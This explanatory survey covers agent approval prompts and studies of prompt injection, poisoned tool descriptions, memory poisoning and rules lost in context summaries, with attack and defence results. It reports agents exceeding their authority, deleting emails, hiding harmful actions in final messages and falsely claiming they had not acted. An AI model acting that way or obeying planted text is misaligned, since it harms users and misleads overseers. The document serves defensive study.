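Many approval prompts let the user approve more than the call in question. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, "Allow Once" is the default for terminal commands, web fetches and file access. The user can instead approve every command that starts the same way, every page on a site, or every file in a folder. These approvals can last for the session or indefinitely, across restarts.

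Such an approval stays in force after the agent's context has changed. Suppose the user allows all emails to the auditor after seeing a harmless one. The agent then reads the vendor's note, fills report.csv with raw rows and emails it to the auditor without asking the user again. The product applies the user's judgement of the first email to later ones written in contexts the user never saw.

OpenAI advises Codex users to keep such rules narrow. A rule for the command that runs a project's tests is safer than one for every command beginning with "python", which could run almost any program. Claude Code suspends very broad rules when auto mode starts and restores them when it ends. When Codex's reviewer model refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer checks it again with the user's approval in view.

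Restrictions can also disappear during a session. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation for these limits at each check, so it can lose one when a summary replaces the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee. Such a rule works well for forbidding a command, but it would be hard to write one for "summary totals only", because whether an email breaks that limit depends on what the attached file contains and how the agent made it.

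### Plans and second agents

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. In most sessions, it cannot edit the project until the user approves the plan, which the user can first change in a text editor. The user then chooses between reviewing each edit and switching to auto mode.

The user sees the plan after the agent's first round of reading, which may already have steered the plan. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning context when the user accepts the plan. This would remove a malicious note the agent had read while planning, but not any step the agent had added to the plan because of it. The agent also keeps reading once work begins, and approving the plan doesn't screen that new material.

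Users could approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes but approves the plan when its approval prompt is open. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Escape first.

Agents can also pass part of their work to a second agent, often called a subagent. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews the task description before the subagent starts, then applies the usual rules to the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report.

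The review of the subagent's report is a check on incoming text, because the report becomes part of the main agent's context. Without this review, a subagent that had read the vendor's note could pass on the note's instructions in its own words. A suspicious report still reaches the main agent with a security warning at the top, so preventing steering depends on how the main agent responds to the warning.

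### How often a person stands between model and action

All of the products in the table can ask a person for approval before an action. Many people build their own automations and decide for themselves whether to include an approval step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 publicly shared automations for n8n, an open-source platform. Each automation, or workflow, is a chain of connected steps. For example, one step might receive an email, the next might have a language model draft a reply, and a third might send it.

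Tang and colleagues wrote software that started at each language-model step and followed the connections for up to six more steps, looking for an action that affects something outside the workflow, such as sending a message. It then checked whether a person had to approve anything along the way.

| What lies between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks or other program logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
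| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person, on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

A workflow may not need a person's approval if no outside action follows the model. Leaving out the last two rows raises the share with a person to 3.9%, or 167 of 4,268. That share overstates human approval in one way, because a workflow counts if a single path from the model to an action includes a person, even when other paths do not. The software could also have missed approval steps with vague names, because it required clear signs such as the phrase "wait for approval".

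Some of the automatic checks are substantial. In one workflow in the study, a model extracts the amounts and vendor from uploaded invoices. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. It sends only ambiguous cases to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. But Tang and colleagues point out that these checks mainly catch malformed or duplicate results. If the model reads the wrong amount and nothing else looks odd, the error can get through.

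The 2.78% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for AI agents in general, because people share templates as examples and companies may add an approval step before using one. Many of the workflows are also simpler than agents. In 31% of them, the model mainly writes text, and only 17% are mainly for planning or carrying out tasks with tools. When the workflow's author has fixed the recipient and the action, planted text is less able to steer the workflow, although it can still change what the message says.

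### Whether the decision governs what happens next

An approval step protects the user only if the software follows the answer. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 (*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, 2026). They looked for actions that ran after someone rejected them and actions that never finished after someone approved them.

In the first test of the models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 customer-service cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action in the 300 rejection runs, and the models completed the approved actions in 293 of the 300 approval runs. In one of the other seven, the agent made one of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the second. Another looks reasonable, since the agent had found a price difference and held off so it could tell the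 customer first.

Deng and colleagues then tested frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Some, such as Agno and Google's Agent Development Kit, request approval for a tool call. Others, such as CrewAI and Mastra, pause at a step in the program and resume when the answer arrives. OpenAI's Agents SDK is closer to the tool-call design, and LangGraph to the step design.

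Several frameworks failed to carry out some approved actions. When a user approved two cancellations and Google's kit received both approvals in one reply, it carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with each model, but never when the approvals arrived separately. After certain pauses, CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It had stored the approvals correctly but no longer tracked the actions as pending. When the researchers repaired that part of the code, CrewAI carried out all 672.

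Lost approvals are mostly a nuisance, unless the approved action was a safety measure, such as cancelling a payment. Agno's failures were more dangerous. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in all four runs with each model. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. In four runs with each model, Agno made the old transfer before it processed the new instruction.

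In these tests, both approvals were correct when the user gave them but no longer correct when the transfer ran. An approval based on what the approver saw, such as the state of an account, is reliable only if the software checks those conditions again immediately before acting.

Replays through OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph showed no lost approvals. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek completed all 36 of their runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed all 18 of its valid runs in each framework. This test was narrower, though, and Deng and colleagues ran the bank-transfer cases only on Agno.

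Finally, Deng and colleagues returned to n8n and ran public workflows with stand-ins for the outside services. Of the 59 workflows in which they could compare an approval with a rejection, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 2.7% to 16.2% for workflows like these, which they had picked because the approval steps were easy to interpret. Three of the four sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the person's answer.

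All four failing workflows would pass an inspection that only looks for an approval step. Tang and colleagues' software looked only for that step, so some of their 167 workflows may include a person whose answer makes no difference. In the fourth failing workflow, a rejection led to a separate branch, but that branch recorded the item's status as "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

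## Experiments on what agents read and remember while working

Researchers plant text in the material an agent reads to measure how often it changes what the agent does. In a typical experiment, the agent has an ordinary task, and a tool result contains planted text meant to make it take a harmful action. Attackers can also plant text in a tool's description. After each run, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did.

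AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Ray took 123 tool calls, works this way. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack) and 35 attacker goals. Its standard attack signs the planted instruction in the user's name. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) ran this attack on 664 combinations of task and goal. It succeeded in 28.5% of them against gpt-oss-20b and 11.7% against Gemma-4-26B, both small open-weight models. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate ranged from 7% in the workspace to 64% in banking, so an average over all four settings is a poor guide to the rate in any one of them.

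A success shows that planted text changed the agent's plan and that the agent carried out the new plan. The count excludes runs in which the agent changed its plan but then failed or did something else unwanted. It also doesn't measure the effect of an approver, because each tool call runs as soon as the model proposes it. An approver could stop anywhere from none to all of the successful attacks, depending on how many harmful calls they recognised. Estimating what an approver would catch requires looking at the actions themselves.

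### A public competition

The largest of these experiments was a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. There were 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message.

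Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding.

These rates count every draft that a participant tried, so an attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of success than the rate for a single attempt. About 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, which is about 60 successes, and these covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. When the organisers reran a sample of these attacks on the other models, 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

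However, participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Real attackers seldom know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with thinking mode off. Newer models may resist better. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

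About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and in about 53% of those cases the agent's final message counted as concealing it. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, took the harmful action far less often, but its final message counted as concealing the action in about 24% of those cases. With either model, a user who relied on the final message would have missed a substantial share of the harmful actions.

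The organisers chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An approver would see a request to mark an email as read, which is normal when sorting an inbox, but no request for the omission. In another kind of scenario, a coding agent asked to fix a bug adds a back door to the program. An approver could catch that by reading the proposed code closely enough.

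### The same email under two instructions

Many defences look for instructions hidden in data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this is the wrong test, because agents often have good reason to act on what an email asks. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions, where the terms are whatever the user has delegated to the agent.

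The experiment used 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. In one version, the clause claims authority, for example that company policy has already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it merely notes that an automated reply would be fine. Each email was combined with two user requests. The assistant should reply if the user has asked it to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user has asked only for a summary of pending legal emails.

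Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta built to detect prompt injection, and measured how well their scores separated the two versions. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a randomly chosen email that claims authority, $x^-$ is a randomly chosen neutral one, and $s$ is the classifier's score. An AUROC of 1 means every email claiming authority scores higher than every neutral one, and random scores would give 0.5. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

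The low scores are unsurprising because neither version contains the kind of language these classifiers learned to detect. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of authority. But it could not determine whether the assistant may reply, because that depends on the user's request. Each email appears once with a request that permits a reply and once with a request that doesn't. Any screen that reads only the email must give it the same score both times, so its AUROC on the question of permission is exactly 0.5. Some claims of authority are true, and a screen that removed them all would remove real approvals.

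The agents often replied to emails when the user had asked only for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the error came from the model ignoring the limits of the user's request. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral ones.

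Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, replied in fewer than 1% of 150 such scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails, using three parallel attempts of up to 15 rounds each. The rewrites succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, most often by fabricating evidence that the user had already agreed. In one case, the agent had flagged the original email as a prompt injection, but after the rewrite it reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the same permission.

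Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that when an agent cannot tell real consent from forged consent, it faces the same trade-off as the approver of the two identical report.csv requests. The proof does not show that such cases always arise, because that depends on what the agent can verify.

Per-action approval should work well when an email claims the user's consent, because the user knows whether they gave it. Someone who asked for a summary and sees a request to send a reply has a clear reason to refuse. Approval works less well when the email claims someone else's consent, such as a department head's approval of a travel refund, because the user may not know whether the claim is true.

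Context can also protect an agent. In a further test, a user delegated a type of task to the agent, and a colleague later asked it for something outside that type. With no earlier messages in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. When the context included earlier, legitimate requests from the same colleague, the rates fell to 7.0% and 24.5%. Removing the history to keep out planted text would also have removed this protection.

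### Agents that believe the planted text

The most direct evidence that steering takes hold before any checkpoint is the reasoning that agents write before they act. Fayyazi and colleagues found that agents on AgentDojo treated the planted text as the user's instruction. gpt-oss-20b mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the calls that this text produced. A detector trained on the model's internal states to recognise actions the agent believes are unauthorised flagged 7% of these calls, no more than its false-alarm rate on harmless calls.

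By the time it proposed the call, the agent had mistaken the attacker's goal for the user's, so it does not appear to have been hiding anything. Asking such an agent to point out suspicious actions would therefore give little protection. Warning the models not to obey instructions in tool results lowered the attack success rate in development tests from 11% to about 8% for Gemma-4, but the rate for gpt-oss-20b stayed at about 26%.

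The 2% figure is limited evidence because it comes from one small model and covers only calls the agent made, which excludes any run in which the agent became suspicious and refused. Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Larger models may doubt more often, although the rewritten emails show that a stronger model can also believe a forged instruction.

Fayyazi and colleagues also built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as the status of a ticket, which determines whether the agent may take a certain action. Four open-weight models took the action in 2% to 13% of runs after reading the fact that made it forbidden.

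Some of these agents then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the approver refused, the agent reported that it had been unable to proceed, although the action had already succeeded. Across 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of cases with such a late request and 8% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from one model, Muse, which made many late requests and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it made one. After adjustment for the model and the type of task, a false report was still 2.8 times as likely when the agent had made a late request. An approval step that depends on the agent to ask is therefore unreliable. The program that runs the tools has to pause the call itself, as Claude Code does.

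### Going beyond what the user asked

Agents also exceed their authority in ordinary circumstances. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases and develops them into a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the request doesn't cover. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts some of the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

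Zhang and colleagues tested four models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

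In 87 matched pairs of tasks from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs when the pressure to do so was ordinary and 17.6% when it was a planted instruction. Ordinary pressure could come from the user's own settings, a file, an old memory or a colleague's message, so a scanner for malicious text would have nothing to find. The benchmark's overall rate is less informative than this comparison, because every task is based on a known failure and includes some pressure toward repeating it. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate for everyday tasks could be much lower.

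The agents could contact a simulated user, who refused any proposal outside the task. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. Because the user never approved an action outside the task, the agents in the 14.0% either did not ask about the forbidden action before taking it or ignored the answer.

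Some of the violations were reads. When asked to find a figure in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and opened a private finance file. An approver who reviews only edits and outgoing messages would not have seen this.

### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also exceed its authority because the user's instruction disappeared when a summary replaced older messages, a step that developers call compaction.

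After a report that the agent OpenClaw had deleted a user's emails without permission, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows an instruction to wait for approval once its context has been summarized. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterward, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction right after the summary reduced the number to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had already redefined the task as deleting emails.

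A user who remembers the instruction would probably refuse the deletion if the agent's software asked for approval. But a model approving the agent's actions could lose the instruction in the same summary, as Claude Code's classifier can.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. The models never broke the rule when they had the full context, but they did in 30% of runs after the context was summarized. In a check on five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. Chen then had some models work from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, so its compliance depended on which model wrote the summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no violations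 under a full context or a faithful summary and 87% under a summary that left out the limits.

Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose most, by 50 percentage points after a summary, compared with 6 points for general safety rules such as not revealing secrets, which models often follow without being told. An attacker can exploit this by planting text designed to make the summary omit a rule. When Chen did this, GLM-5.1's violations rose from 0% to 22%. The planted text did not need to include a request for the harmful action, because an ordinary user request came later.

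How often a summary drops an instruction varies widely between studies. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, only 17% of instructions remained after summarisation. But they usually placed a single instruction at the start of a very long conversation, often assembled from unrelated pieces, and mostly used open-weight models to summarise it. Chen's summaries were unusually short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

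Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had specified. The losses were uneven, though:

| What the user specified | Share that summaries dropped |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

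An agent can often recover the features by rereading its own files, but a limit such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues also ran three long benchmarks with models from late 2025 and early 2026. In one, which had three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules do not explain why they started cheating.

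A simple remedy is to store the user's limits separately and add them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions this way, and Chen reduced violations to zero with about 47 extra tokens. The software must first recognise which sentences are limits, which is harder when users state them in passing.

### Memory carried into later sessions

A summary affects one session, but many agents also store information for later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that presents forwarding invoices to a certain address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

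The experiment chained AgentDojo tasks into sequences and planted text once, in the first session. Each later session started with an empty context, to which the memory system added whatever it selected as relevant. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from 2026, and was tested with five memory systems.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the planted text | Later tasks for which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such later task |
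|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

The memory systems differ mainly in how they select and rewrite information. Mem0 extracts facts from a session and so loses some of the planted text, while Graphiti stores nearly all of it but retrieves it less often. Even when the text was retrieved, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. When another model refined the text for each memory system, the share of affected runs rose to between 30% and 71%.

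When an agent acted on the planted instruction, the memory system could also record that action. Later sessions could then retrieve both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it.

A fuller memory weakened the effect. Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory and then mixed tasks from all four settings. Agents acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and agents using Letta never did. With Memora, though, agents still acted on it at least once in 45% of runs.

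Earlier experiments reported more alarming results. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites one attack that stored its text over 95% of the time and whose success rate was usually above 70%, but notes that it was tested in largely idealised settings. *MemPoison* (2026) found corruption in 55% to 67% of cases across ten undefended agents. MemoryDojo confirms that planted text is easy to store in most systems, but it found that the text leads to action much less often.

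Products in everyday use have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that planted memories affected later sessions in the agents OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes was more vulnerable, partly because it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session.

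Storage can also remove information about who said something. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

Without such a label, even an approver who reads the full log of the current session may see only a statement that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. The evidence that a stranger wrote it is in an earlier session. A user might still notice that they never expressed that preference, but a model acting as approver would have little reason to question it.

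## Experiments on tool descriptions

Planted text in an email can steer an agent only once the agent opens the email. A tool's description can steer it as soon as the user connects the tool. The point comes from Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 article by a security company, which sets out the order of events:

1. The user connects the agent to a tool server.
2. The agent's software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format.
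3. The software adds all of this text to the model's context.
4. The user makes a request, and the model reads it together with every description.
5. The model proposes a tool call, and an approval prompt can appear for the first time.

By step 5, a tool description may already have changed the agent's plan, including how it uses other tools. Suppose the user in the invoice task has also connected a currency converter from a little-known developer, whose description includes an instruction to copy invoice emails to an outside address. The agent may do this with the trusted email tool and never call the converter. An approver could notice the extra address, but the approval prompt would name only the email tool, so it wouldn't show that the instruction came from the converter.

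Trail of Bits tried this with a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. The tool's description led Claude Desktop and other applications to add an extra command whenever the user asked for a shell command. The extra command opened the user's home folder to everyone with an account on the machine. A user who knew the command would have spotted the problem, but people often use assistants for work they don't know well, so many would have approved it.

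### Attack rates

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large benchmark of these attacks. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a tool whose description contained planted instructions. An attack counted as a success only if the agent proposed the harmful action through one of the server's legitimate tools. The benchmark recorded the proposed call without running it.

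Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. The most effective attacks, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases, changed a detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. An approver who expects an email could easily miss the change. Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

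Wang and colleagues also tested planted text from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks through tool results, in tool descriptions. With reasoning on, this text succeeded against Qwen3-8b in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for text written for descriptions. They suggest two reasons for the difference. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model chooses its next step, whereas a description is one of many the software loaded earlier. The InjecAgent text also contained only a command, with nothing to connect it to the user's request.

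This comparison used only one model and did not include how often the older text succeeded in tool results on that model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It still shows that an agent can resist one attack placed in a tool description and be vulnerable to another written for descriptions, so a test of one channel is weak evidence about the other.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, isolated tool descriptions as the cause. Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases covering harms such as leaking passwords and deleting files. In each case, the user's request and the tool's code are harmless, and only the description contains the attack. Agents ran each case five times in a sealed test environment, and the researchers inspected the files and logs to see whether the harm had occurred.

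The eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, caused the harm in 72% to almost 100% of runs. They also completed the user's task in 92% to almost 100% of runs, so a user who judged by the result would usually have seen nothing wrong. The harm rates are much higher than MCPTox's, even for the same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 89% here and 34% in MCPTox. The rates therefore depend heavily on the test cases and are a poor guide to how often a real attack would work.

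Some agents noticed the damage afterward and tried to repair it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues see this as a promising defence, but an agent cannot take back data that has already left the computer.

The newest models do far better, at least against known attacks. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 18 models through 12 frameworks in July 2026. They used 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which placed the attack text in a tool's description. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict.

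| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues had concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The Mistral models still fit this pattern, but the Claude models now show the opposite. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. However, the scenarios came from published attacks. Some models may have seen similar ones in training, so their low rates might not hold for new wording.

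Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all 12 frameworks and found that none checked the content of a tool description before passing it to the model. Agno's approval prompt also doesn't show the user which description led to the call.

In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. That remark would have given an approver good reason to refuse, but an approver shown only the call would not have seen it.

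### Separating one tool from another

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences against planted text in tool results also work against planted text in tool descriptions. They used AgentDojo's tasks and altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing tools that agents rarely use. The altered text was meant to make the agent misuse more sensitive tools, for example by sending money to the attacker. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

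The table compares five existing defences with the researchers' own, Tool-Guard. Each pair of figures shows the results without the defence, then with it. The rates without a defence differ partly because the researchers adapted the attacks to Drift and Progent.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore stray instructions | 42% → 20% | 80% → 76% |
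| Hiding tools that seem irrelevant to the task | 42% → 10% | 78% → 69% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 39% → 43% | 76% → 86% |
| Drift, which enforces rules on tool use | 21% → 25% | 76% → 68% |
| Progent, which restricts tool permissions | 32% → 20% | 73% → 43% |
| Tool-Guard | 43% → 2% | 76% → 72% |

Tool-Guard checks each tool call before it runs. A language model judges whether the tool fits the user's task and whether the call's details, such as an account number, come from either the user's request or earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard blocks it and moves the tool to a separate list. The agent then plans its next step twice, once with each list, each time seeing only the descriptions on that list.

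For example, suppose a balance-checking tool's description leads the agent to propose paying a stranger. Tool-Guard blocks the payment and moves the payment tool to the separate list. The agent can still use the payment tool to pay a bill the user mentioned, but it no longer sees the balance tool's description when it considers doing so.

Shi and colleagues then removed the separation and kept only the checks. The attack success rate stayed at 2%, so the checks on individual calls did nearly all the blocking. But the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 59% to 27%. Refusing a call leaves the planted description in the context, where it can steer the next attempt. A person who keeps refusing bad calls would likewise stop the harm without getting the work done.

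This is good evidence for checking at the moment of action, as long as the approver can compare the call with the user's request and earlier results. But the attacks were fairly easy to recognise this way, because most sent money or messages somewhere the user had not mentioned. Tool-Guard had trouble when the attacker's action resembled the user's request. In one failed case, the user wanted a summary of a colleague's article sent to another colleague, while the attacker wanted messages posted to a different channel. The invoice task would be even harder, because the auditor is the right recipient.

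Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long. A banking task went from about 4 seconds to 15, which would matter little for background work but would annoy someone waiting for an answer.

### Tracing a call to a description

An approver would find it easier to judge a call if the prompt named the descriptions that had influenced it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, try to recover this information from the model's attention scores, internal numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. For every tool that the agent did not call, their system computes a ratio:

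$$\alpha_s = \frac{w(s)}{w(u) + w(c)}$$

Here $s$ is the description of the uncalled tool, $u$ is the user's request, and $c$ is the description of the tool the agent called. A text's weight $w$ is the sum of the squared attention scores linking the call to that text, after a filter removes words that attract attention regardless of their meaning. If the currency converter's description has a weight of 0.6, the user's request 0.2 and the email tool's description 0.3, the ratio is 1.2. MindGuard flags a call when any ratio exceeds a set threshold, and identifies the tool responsible.

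With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls by Qwen3-8b. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal calls made with a poisoned description in the context, and none made without one. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share caught to 97.1%, but also raised the false alarm rate with a poisoned description present to 13.1%. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time on every model tested.

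These models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the method needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a developer who rents one over the internet usually does not. Attention also suggests influence without proving it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The ratio also flags any strong influence from an uncalled tool, although some of it is legitimate. Shaikh and Montaruli found harmless descriptions that direct the model to a related tool, for example to read a text file, and these could trigger false alarms. Even an imperfect trace could still help. If the prompt for the email to the auditor mentioned the currency converter, the user would have a reason to look at the converter's description. Tracking where data came from might not give the same warning, because a system that trusts the agent's plan can mistake a planted address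 for one the user supplied.

### Descriptions that persuade

A tool's description can also influence an agent's choices by praising the tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. After they added a sentence calling that tool the most effective and urging its use, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. With a combination of edits, the edited tool received more than 11 times as much use as the original.

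In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise without any instruction, using phrases that made no checkable claim, such as "world-class". He fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 53% to 96% of trials, and how often GPT-5.4-mini did from 47% to 90%. A checkable fact about the tool worked about as well as a single superlative. Both GPT models are small, but in a separate exploratory test Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred the tool with sales language, choosing it in 68% of trials.

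Often the praised tool would have done the job just as well. But when the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 51% of trials, up from 16% without praise. In one case, the user needed to handle a 300 MB file and the tool accepted at most 5 MB. Praise never led either model to choose a tool for the wrong region or language, perhaps because those mismatches are easier to spot.

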